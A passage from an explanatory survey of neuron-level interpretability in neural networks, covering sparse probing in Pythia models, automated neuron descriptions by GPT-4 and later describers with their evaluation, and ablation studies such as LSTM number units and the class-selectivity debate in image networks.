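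For larger sets, the researchers used adaptive thresholding. They trained a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, retrained, and repeated this until one neuron was left.

### What the score shows as k grows

If the F1 score is high at $k = 1$ and then stays flat, one neuron carries most of the information the probe can use. If the score starts low and levels off at $k = 5$, a small group of neurons carries it. For some features, the score keeps rising as more neurons are added. Probes for whether a factual statement was false did poorly with few neurons and improved until about $k = 1{,}024$, where accuracy reached 90%. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even this probe detected the model's response to an unexpected word rather than falsehood.

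A probe can score low at $k = 1$ and high at $k = 3$ even without superposition. A model could represent living female footballers with three monosemantic neurons, one for being alive, one for being female and one for playing football. It could also represent athletes with a separate neuron for each sport. Researchers can check for the second case because only one of the neurons should activate for a given athlete. The first case is harder to distinguish from superposition.

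### Models and features

The study covers seven Pythia models, trained on the same text in the same order, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 MLP neurons. The researchers tested more than 100 yes-or-no features in ten collections: natural languages, programming languages, sources of text, parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, word forms, plain-text properties such as capital letters, two-word compounds, elements of LaTeX documents, and facts about people.

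"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" used F1 to find candidate neurons, then looked separately at its two components, precision (the share of tokens flagged by the probe that have the feature) and recall (the share of tokens with the feature that the probe flags). In Pythia-6.9B, a neuron in layer 8 had high recall but low precision for passive verbs, because it activated on all of them but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles. A neuron in layer 9 had the opposite profile for verbs in general, activating on most verbs but not on passive ones. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, although both are clearly related to one.

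### Word pairs in early layers

Pythia processes "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something quite different from its parts. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 such word pairs and looked for neurons that detect them. For each pair, they collected 2,000 passages ending with the pair, 4,000 ending with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending with its second word preceded by a different word. The probe used only the activations on the last token.

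For every pair, many single neurons separated the three groups almost perfectly. But on ordinary text, the same neurons also activated for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model responds to "prime factors", but also to "International Coven" (the start of "Covenant"). In 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who read only those 20 examples would have missed the response to "prime factors".

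A group of polysemantic neurons can together identify a phrase precisely. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 for "social security" and for hundreds of other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their activations then sum to 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that behave much like this. Each responds to some other inputs more strongly than to "social security", but their summed activations separate the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

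Word pairs suit this arrangement because only one pair can end at a given token, so no two of these features are active at once. This avoids the overlap that caused the worst errors in the toy models.

The 50 best neurons in a layer also detected the pairs better than the 50 best coordinates after a random change of axes, which would be unexpected if features lay in arbitrary directions.

This is strong evidence of polysemantic neurons, but the evidence of superposition is less direct. By the researchers' definition, conclusive proof requires finding more features than neurons, and they tested 21 pairs in layers with thousands of neurons. They otherwise rely on a plausible argument that models have more features to represent than neurons. For example, GPT-3 has roughly 5 million neurons but probably stores information about more people than that.

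They also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. Suppose a network extends the toy models' pentagon to $n$ features spaced evenly around a circle, only one of which can be active at a time. To recover them exactly with a ReLU, it needs directions of length $\alpha$ and a bias $b$, where

$$\alpha^2 = \frac{1}{1 - \cos(2\pi/n)}, \qquad b = -\alpha^2 \cos(2\pi/n)$$

With 20 features instead of the pentagon's five, the length nearly quadruples to 4.5 and the bias falls to −19.4. More superposition should therefore produce larger weights and more negative biases. This pattern was strongest in the early layers of all seven models, and the researchers infer that the first quarter of MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest. But they acknowledge that the calculation describes storage in the residual stream, not in MLP neurons. The universal neurons in GPT-2 also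 have large weights and negative biases, and many of them seem to respond to a single feature, so the pattern is a poor way to tell polysemantic neurons from monosemantic ones.

### Context neurons in middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues expected features of a whole passage, such as its language, to be more likely to have dedicated neurons. These features are relevant to almost every token and occur alongside many other features, so interference would be harmful.

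"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and trained probes to predict the passage's natural language, programming language or source from these averages. It then recorded the most predictive neurons' activations on every token to rule out neurons for narrower features, such as French nouns, which could also have a high average on French text. Most of the neurons that passed this check were in middle layers. They include neurons for French, for US patents and for the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but neuron 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia-1B activates on it only in Go code.

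Setting a context neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting text in that context and had almost no effect elsewhere. In the smallest model, removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8%. In the largest, which has over 40 times as many neurons, the increase was 0.2%. The models evidently use these neurons to predict text in the matching context, but the largest model hardly depends on any single French neuron.

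Results were weaker for neurons linked to facts about people. Removing a single neuron that predicts a person's gender or occupation, or whether they are alive, barely affected the model's answers to questions about these facts. Other neurons may carry the same information, or these neurons may only respond to a fact that earlier layers have already computed.

### Why a good score does not prove monosemanticity

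Some context neurons do not match their labels exactly. The French neuron also activates on French names in texts in other languages, and many of the code neurons do not activate inside comments. Whether such a neuron is monosemantic depends partly on what counts as French or as code. The French examples also come only from European Parliament proceedings.

Rare features are a bigger problem. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the full text. Most of its other activations were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen non-title tokens to affect the score much.

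A neuron's F1 can be much lower on ordinary text than on a balanced test set. Suppose a neuron activates on every title token and on 1% of all other tokens. In a test set with 1,000 tokens of each kind, it activates on 10 non-title tokens and has an F1 of 0.995. If only one token in 1,000 belongs to a title in ordinary text, a million tokens contain 1,000 title tokens and about 10,000 others that activate the neuron. Titles then account for only 9% of its activations, and its F1 falls to 0.17.

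The choice of negative examples also matters in another way. A neuron for politics in general could score well on a dataset for detecting politicians if the dataset contains only names, and a neuron for any person could score well if it compares politicians' names with random words. Even a test that rules out both covers only the alternatives that the researcher has thought of. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that detect athletes in particular sports, but average activations over the whole vocabulary showed that most of them respond to anything about the sport, and the supposed ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

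### What changes with model size

To compare models of different sizes, the researchers reduced $k$ from 256 to 1 for each feature and recorded the best F1 in any layer. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to reach a given score, but the trend depended on the feature:

- **Dedicated neurons appear.** Facts about people and some contexts have a good single neuron only in models above a certain size. One explanation is that larger models learn features in order of usefulness and get further down the list.
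- **Neurons split.** A small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capitals then needs more neurons in the larger model.
- **Little changes.** Parts of speech and word pairs need about the same number of neurons at every size.

Some features followed no clear pattern, and some simple text properties had sparser representations in the smallest models. The explanations for the first two patterns are plausible, but the study did not trace individual neurons as they split. Larger models also have many more neurons, so their best neuron would probably score higher even if the typical neuron were no more specialised.

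### How the design differs from linguistic correlation analysis

Linguistic correlation analysis also uses labelled text and a linear classifier, but differs in most other respects.

| | Linguistic correlation analysis | Sparse probing |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Entry of a layer's output | MLP neuron |
| Labels | All the tags of a task together | One yes-or-no feature at a time |
| Layers | All together | One at a time |
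| Limit on neurons | L1 and L2 penalties | At most $k$ |
| Result | A ranking of all neurons | A set of neurons for each $k$ |

A penalty does not determine how many neurons count as important, so Dalvi and colleagues had to add a threshold, such as 25% of the classifier's total weight. With a hard limit, the researcher chooses the number directly and measures the resulting loss in accuracy. The limit also makes memorization harder, since a one-neuron probe can only set a threshold on a single value. This argument is much weaker at $k = 256$, and Gurnee and colleagues did not support it with a selectivity test.

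Their comparison of selection methods gives some idea of how much the penalty matters. When they ranked neurons by the weights of an L1 probe, much as Dalvi and colleagues did, they found slightly worse single neurons than with the mean difference but slightly better groups of eight. These weights seem to be a better guide to which neurons work well together than to which one works best alone.

The two groups also treated unexpected responses differently. Dalvi and colleagues labeled neuron 1925 "Month" even though it also responded to "presidential". Gurnee and colleagues were testing for polysemanticity, so they ran promising neurons on hundreds of millions of tokens to find such exceptions. Dalvi and colleagues might have found many more polysemantic neurons with the same check.

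*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* draws on the BERT-era work, though it uses different terms. It credits Dalvi and colleagues and Durrani and colleagues with identifying sparsely represented features, but its definition of a neuron excludes the hidden-state dimensions that the BERT study examined. It argues that there is little reason to expect sparsity in a transformer's layer outputs, because they lack a privileged basis. It also cites the BERT redundancy study when discussing why removing fact neurons had so little effect.

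The paper presents the exact search as an answer to Antverg and Belinkov's objection that a probe can be accurate even when the neurons are badly ranked. The search only partly answers this objection, because it is restricted to a shortlist of neurons and has a time limit. Ablation is still needed to address their other objection, that a model may not use the information a probe finds.

### Sparse probing as a score for autoencoders

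Since 2024, researchers have also used sparse probes to evaluate sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder separates a model's features properly, one of its units should be enough to detect a familiar concept. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) included this among eight standard tests, which it applied to more than 200 autoencoders. It chose units by mean difference and focused on $k = 1$. The autoencoders' scores fell within a narrow range, but all were clearly higher than the score of a probe on the same number of residual-stream dimensions, which was 0.65 in Gemma-2-2B.

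An autoencoder may do well on this test without having learned meaningful features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained versions in which some weights were frozen at random values or had to stay close to them. These scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. The autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 units, compared with 2,304 dimensions in the residual stream. Some of their advantage over the residual stream may therefore come from giving the probe 32 times as many units to choose from.

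The score is also noisy. Chanin (2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*) tested the same autoencoder five times and calculated that scores from two single runs of the standard one-unit test must differ by at least 0.035 to show a real difference. Using 113 datasets instead of 5 reduced this threshold to 0.004. Chanin also trained autoencoders on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. One-unit scores for single features had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how well the autoencoders had recovered the true directions. With 16 units, however, nearly all the autoencoders scored above 99%, even though some had recovered the directions much better than others.

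Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger collection of 113 datasets for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, taking 30 of them from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They found that probes on autoencoder units did no better overall than ordinary probes on the residual stream, even when training examples were scarce or some labels were wrong.

Some of the best single units had little to do with the intended concept. One distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop. Another unit detected the phrase "living room", one of the 21 original word pairs, with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test passages into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the unit did not respond to the French phrase.

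## Describing neurons from the text that activates them

A probe can find only features that a researcher has labelled. Researchers can also start with a neuron, collect the words or passages that activate it most strongly, and describe what these have in common. This can reveal roles that nobody thought to test, but the strongest activations are a tiny and unusual sample of what a neuron does.

### Word lists and heatmaps

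For a few neurons in their English–French translation model, Dalvi and colleagues listed the ten words that activated each one most strongly. The label "Month" doesn't explain why "presidential" is sixth on that neuron's list, ahead of April and May, or why March, June and November are missing. The list for neuron 1590, labelled "Cardinality", contains only two-digit numbers, such as 50, 10 and 51. It doesn't show whether 7 or 2,000 would also activate the neuron, so "two-digit numbers" fits the evidence as well as "numbers".

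Word lists also leave out context, which heatmaps (text coloured by a neuron's activation) preserve. Bau and colleagues found a neuron for numbers at the start of a sentence. A word list would have made it look like an ordinary number neuron, but a heatmap of ten test sentences shows the difference. Another heatmap shows that a neuron for years such as "2015" also responds to "7439th" and "10.15", which have four digits too. Heatmaps reveal such mistakes because they colour every word, but a person can read only a limited number of sentences.

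### Logical formulas over concepts

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) replaced loose labels with logical formulas. They first turned each neuron's activation into a yes or no by applying a threshold. Then they compared the set $N$ of inputs that activate the neuron with the set $C$ of inputs that satisfy a concept, using the same measure as the overlap method that Fan and colleagues tested:

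$$\mathrm{IoU}(N, C) = \frac{|N \cap C|}{|N \cup C|}$$

The search starts with the best single concepts, combines them using AND, OR and NOT, and keeps only the highest-scoring formulas at each length.

Suppose a neuron activates on 100 inputs, of which 60 contain "sleeping" and the other 40 contain "sitting". In the whole dataset, 80 inputs contain "sleeping" and 60 others contain "sitting". The formula "sleeping" scores 60/120, or 0.5, and "sleeping OR sitting" scores 100/140, or 0.71.

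Mu and Andreas applied the method to image classifiers and to a model for natural language inference, the task of judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. In the language experiment, they studied hidden units of the classifier that compares the two sentences, using concepts that were mostly words and parts of speech in either sentence. Many neurons detected shallow cues, such as the word "nobody" in the hypothesis, which often signals a contradiction in the training data. Neurons that matched their formulas well tended to be associated with lower accuracy in this model, but with higher accuracy in the image classifiers. A neuron can therefore have a clear role and still reflect the model's reliance on a shallow cue.

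Allowing longer formulas can't lower the best score, so some of the improvement may come from fitting quirks of the dataset. The search also can't find a concept outside its list. But formulas can describe polysemantic neurons more fully than a one-phrase label, because they can join two unrelated concepts with OR instead of dropping one.

### The interpretability illusion

A description can fit a neuron's top examples perfectly and still depend on which texts the researcher used. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels, and ran them through BERT-base. They represented each sentence by the final-layer vector of the special token at the start of BERT's input, and treated each of the vector's 768 dimensions as a neuron.

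The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with dates. In the novels, the top sentences described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a convincing pattern and probably looked no further.

To find out how common this is, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the same space, or random sentences. The annotators did not know which sets were random.

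| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, as one would expect in a vector without a privileged basis. A common theme among the sentences that most activate a neuron is therefore no evidence that BERT uses that particular dimension for anything. Each neuron also had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections.

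Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. The first is that each collection occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction come from a different region for each collection. A linear classifier could tell the collections apart with high accuracy.

The second is that BERT places similar sentences close together. If a cluster of questions about songs lies furthest out along a dimension, all ten top sentences will be about songs, even if sentences further along that dimension are not generally more related to songs. Some sentences are also extreme in many directions. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora questions accounted for 48% of all top activations. But the illusion remained when the researchers removed these outliers.

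The third reason is that people see patterns too readily. One annotator found an average of 1.6 patterns per set, while two others found fewer than 0.6.

Some dimensions do have a consistent meaning in a loose sense. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often 915 common words appeared in each group. For 1.9% of word–neuron pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups in all four collections. If the collections were independent, chance alone would produce this about once in 13 million pairs. But these trends were spread across many dimensions. The frequency of the quotation mark, for example, changed steadily along 125 of the 768. Such trends are hard to find by reading a neuron's ten top sentences, because each sentence contains many words and the ten may share something else.

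The experiment covers one vector per sentence, so its figures don't apply directly to MLP neurons. But top examples can mislead for MLP neurons too. For instance, the strongest activations of Gurnee and colleagues' "prime factors" neuron were mostly on German words.

### Descriptions written by GPT-4

Reading examples by hand is far too slow for a whole model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the process with GPT-4 and applied it to all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes, set out the three steps:

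1. **Explain.** GPT-4 receives the 20 excerpts, out of 50,000, that activate the neuron most strongly, along with the activation on each token. It writes a short description.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a useless description.

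The scoring text includes both excerpts that strongly activate the neuron and random excerpts. Random excerpts alone would rarely activate the neuron, leaving the simulator little to predict.

A description can also be scored by its effect on the model's output. Let $m(x)$ be the model's predictions for text $x$, $s(x)$ the simulated activations of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ its average activation. The ablation score is

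$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far two sets of predictions differ. The score is 1 if replacing the real activations with the simulated ones changes nothing, and 0 if the simulated ones are no better than the average. This is expensive to compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

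The average correlation was only 0.151. In its announcement of the study, OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of descriptions score poorly, though over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. A later count found about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI said that most of these neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting ones. Scores were lower for neurons in deeper layers and much lower for those in larger models.

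A low score could mean that GPT-4 wrote a bad description, that it simulated a good one badly, or that the neuron has no short description. GPT-4 was part of the problem, since humans wrote better descriptions. But the choice of unit seems to matter too. In layer 10, where neurons averaged 0.147, Bills and colleagues searched for directions that were easier to describe. They alternated between describing a direction and adjusting it to fit the simulated activations. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions averaged 0.718. The comparison favours the directions, because the procedure optimised them for the same score. Still, GPT-4 could describe these directions much better than it could describe the layer's neurons.

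### Scoring a description by precision and recall

Even the best of these descriptions did poorly on a stricter test. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treated a description as a prediction that the neuron activates on all text that fits the description and on no other text. They measured precision, the share of fitting phrases that activate the neuron, and recall, the share of activating phrases that fit the description.

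Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to "days of the week", and a researcher tests it on 50 phrases:

| | Neuron activates | Neuron does not activate |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase contains a day of the week | 12 | 8 |
| Phrase contains no day of the week | 12 | 18 |

Precision is 12/20, or 0.60, and recall is 12/24, or 0.50. Their harmonic mean, F1, is 2 × 0.60 × 0.50 / (0.60 + 0.50), or 0.55. A narrower description might be more precise but miss more of the activating phrases. If five of the phrases contain "Wednesday" and all five activate the neuron, the description "Wednesday" has a precision of 1, a recall of 5/24 and an F1 of 0.34.

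Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 of the neurons that had scored at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 wrote 20 words or phrases that fit it and placed them in sentences. To find activations that the description misses, they searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fits. Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. One neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

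The original score misses such errors because it uses five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance of this is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%. A description with a precision of 0.5 will therefore almost always get a perfect score.

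Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had been shown only the strongest ones. Some of the shortfall in recall may therefore come from weak activations that the descriptions were never meant to cover. The descriptions can also be vague. More than 30% of those for GPT-2 XL contain "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta.

The researchers also tested whether a description could predict the activity of several neurons together. They chose the neurons whose own descriptions were most similar to it, or chose neurons at random, and trained a linear probe on their activations. These are the F1 scores:

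| Neurons in the probe | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by description | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Chosen at random | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

The descriptions clearly help when choosing one neuron, but hardly help when choosing 16. Similarly, 100 random dimensions of BERT were nearly enough to label parts of speech.

### A causal check on the descriptions

A description can also be accurate about when a neuron activates without explaining what the neuron does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or helping to count sentences.

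Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons whose descriptions concern numbers, verbs, times or places affect how GPT-2 XL handles these concepts. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons encode the year, setting them to the values they have for 2000 should change the answer to 2001. The actual tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital.

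The researchers replaced growing shares of the neurons, starting with those whose descriptions had the highest scores. On most tasks, this worked no better than choosing neurons at random, though it did somewhat better on numbers. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations followed the relevant words worked far better on every task, but this method had the advantage of using the test inputs. In the first layer, replacing the top 20% of neurons by this measure produced 80% of the effect of replacing the whole layer. That is still over a thousand neurons, and the researchers found no task where replacing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

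This is strong evidence against using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence that single neurons have no causal role, because the test required a complete switch from one answer to another. A neuron that contributes a small part of the information about a year would fail that test.

### Better describers

More recent describers do much better on the original score. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about five cents each. A neuron in this model can have strongly negative or positive activations, so they described the two sides separately. One neuron's activations are most negative on text about the Pacific Northwest and most positive on words such as "east" and "eastern".

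They trained a smaller model to write descriptions, generated 25 for each side of a neuron and kept the best. They also trained the simulator that scored them. Generating many candidates matters a great deal. For one neuron in the last layer, four of the five published candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.28, with guesses such as "technical information". The fifth listed word fragments including "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. A researcher who generated only one description could easily have concluded that this neuron has no clear role.

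Choi and colleagues compared their descriptions of 100 random neurons with those written by a human expert. The expert, one of the paper's authors, spent six hours on the task and could revise each description after seeing its score.

| Simulator | Automatic descriptions | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Prompted only | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The average of 0.61 is not directly comparable with the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL, because the two studies used different models, texts and simulators. Switching back to a prompted simulator lowers the score of the same descriptions to 0.38. A trained simulator may also learn to exploit wording that would not help a person.

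These results tell us more about the programs that describe neurons than about the neurons themselves. They show that many of the early failures were due to GPT-4, and that a program can now describe a neuron's strongest activations about as well as an expert can. But Choi and colleagues scored descriptions on 20 excerpts with top activations and only five random ones, so a description that is too broad can still score well. They note that the model's behaviour sometimes depends on activations below the top range, and that some "bible" neurons are active on text that has nothing to do with the Bible.

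The scores partly reflect differences between neurons. The neurons that the program described poorly tended to be the ones that the expert also described poorly, which suggests that some neurons are harder to describe than others. In several layers, the scores also form two separate groups, one high and one low. This could be because some neurons have clear roles and others don't, although the two groups appear only in scores from the trained simulator.

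Researchers have since worked on the scoring as well as the descriptions. EleutherAI, a research group, notes that simulation favours broad descriptions. If a unit responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the predictions of a simulator that marks every "stop" can still correlate highly with the unit's activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces five other ways to score descriptions, though it applies them to sparse autoencoder units. For vision networks, *Beyond Top Activations* compares descriptions with a neuron's full range of activations and makes human ratings about 40 times cheaper.

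Using a stronger language model to describe a neuron does not necessarily settle what the neuron responds to. The website Neuronpedia lists two descriptions of one neuron in GPT-2 Small, written from the same kind of prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's description is personal names or locations, while GPT-5's is a particular basketball player and sequences of repeated numerals. The site gives no score for either description.

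Such disagreements are less surprising if the neuron responds to several things and each description covers only some of them. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from this premise. Its language-model agents break a neuron's responses into simple conditions they can test one by one, group similar conditions into clusters, and describe each cluster separately. For example, one neuron might have a cluster for causes and another for uses of prepositions. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, a version without the final refinement step found about five clusters per neuron and scored 0.453. The number of clusters also depends on how finely the clustering algorithm divides similar conditions, so five clusters are not necessarily five unrelated features.

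## Removing neurons and changing their values

GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL were little help in choosing neurons that change the model's answers. To learn what a neuron does for a model, researchers have to intervene by deleting it or setting it to a chosen value, then check whether the output changes as they predicted.

### Erasing neurons in translation models

Bau and colleagues checked their rankings of neurons that recur across models by deleting neurons. They ran the encoder of an English–Spanish model, set the chosen neurons to zero in the hidden state of every source word, and let the decoder translate. They measured the damage in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 of how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation. Dalvi and colleagues ran a similar test on their own cross-model ranking.

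| Study | What the researchers erased | BLEU lost, top of ranking | BLEU lost, bottom of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | 50 of 500 neurons | 15 to 20 | 2 to 3 |
| Bau and colleagues | 5 SVCCA directions | 15 | not given |
| Dalvi and colleagues | 50 of 2,000 neurons | 15 to 20 | 0.5 |

A loss of 15 to 20 points is very large. Erasing five SVCCA directions did about as much damage as erasing 50 neurons, probably because the top directions mostly identify the current word, and the model spreads that information over many neurons. The comparison somewhat overstates the directions' importance, because erasing even one of them changes all 500 entries of the hidden state.

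Comparing the top-ranked neurons with the bottom-ranked ones can also exaggerate how special the top ones are, because the bottom ones may be unusually unimportant. Deleting 50 random neurons would be a better comparison for deleting the top 50. Still, the results show that neurons don't all matter equally.

Dalvi and colleagues found the same pattern in LSTM language models, which became worse at predicting text when the top neurons were removed. In the translation model, removing neurons by the semantic ranking did slightly more damage than removing them by the part-of-speech ranking, though both did less than removing them by the cross-model ranking.

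These results don't link a particular neuron to a particular function, because BLEU combines different kinds of translation error into one score, and 50 neurons can each have a different role.

### Number units in an LSTM language model

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) reported a much more specific result in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They deleted one neuron at a time and tested subject-verb agreement. The model was an LSTM with two hidden layers of 650 units, trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. After "the boys near the car", the model should give "greet" a higher probability than "greets", although the nearest noun is singular.

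Lakretz and colleagues set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn. Only two deletions consistently reduced the model's accuracy on the hard sentences to about chance, which is 50%. In the table, a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Example | All units | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100% | – | – |
| the boys greet | 100% | – | – |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |
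| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. When the model reads a singular subject, the input gate of unit 988 opens and the unit stores a negative value. The input gate then closes, so that a later noun such as "cars" cannot overwrite the value, while the forget gate stays open enough to preserve it. Just before the verb, the output gate releases the value, and the weights from the unit to the output layer shift the scores of singular and plural verb forms in opposite directions. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects.

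These gates need a signal that the verb has arrived. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure by training a linear model to predict how deeply each word is nested in the sentence. Unit 1150, which had one of the largest weights, stays active from the subject to its verb, even when another clause comes between them, and drops immediately afterwards. It has exceptionally strong positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and strong negative connections to their input gates. While active, it therefore preserves the number units' stored values and blocks new ones.

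The model still handled short sentences after both deletions because it also encodes number elsewhere. Ten more units track the number of the most recent noun, whether or not it is the subject. Deleting these ten together hurt performance on the easy sentences significantly more than deleting random sets of ten did. The network therefore has two encodings of grammatical number, a focused one that works over long distances and a more distributed one that works only over short distances.

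This is some of the best evidence that a single neuron can have an interpretable role, because the deletions, the activations and the weights all support the same account. The key findings also held in models trained from other random seeds. The test sentences were artificial, with a vocabulary of 20 subject and object nouns and 15 verbs, but deleting unit 776 also lowered accuracy on sentences from a natural corpus, from 93.9% to 75.3%. Deleting unit 988 had no comparable effect on that corpus, so a researcher who tested only natural sentences would have missed its role.

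### The dispute over selective units in image networks

A year earlier, a study of image classifiers had cast doubt on the whole approach. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons with a clear preference matter more than others. They measured a unit's preference by its class selectivity, which has nothing to do with the selectivity of a probe:

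$$\text{class selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, while one that responds only to cats scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then deleted units and measured how much performance fell. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a unit's class selectivity had a rank correlation of 0.095 with its importance. In a network that classifies small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mainly in the early layers. In a large network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, selective units were no more important than others. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective units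 may be misleading. They also found that networks that had memorised random labels depended more on single units than networks that had learned real patterns.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Deleting a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

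For more than half of the units in the same layer, deleting the unit cut accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some large losses would occur by chance when a researcher picks the worst of 365 classes, each with 200 test images. But chance would not explain why deleting a waterfall unit reduced accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Deleting the five most important units for a class cut accuracy on that class by 28 points on average, while deleting random units made almost no difference.

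The two sets of results are compatible. A later review, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), reports a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.22 between a unit's class selectivity and the largest loss in any class when that unit is deleted. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that deleting single units can mislead if several units carry the same information, and cannot show whether a network had to learn selective units.

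The number units fit Zhou and colleagues' argument well. Unit 988 hardly affected the average over natural sentences but was essential for singular subjects followed by plural nouns. To test a neuron's supposed role, a researcher needs examples in which that role makes a difference.

### What replaces a deleted neuron

A network cannot run with a value missing from a vector, so removing a neuron means replacing its value with another. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the neuron's average value over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses its value on a different, randomly chosen input.

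Li and Janson (2024) explain why the choice of replacement value matters in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Replacing a value deletes information about the input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. But the new value can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The model may then treat the input as a different one, or produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

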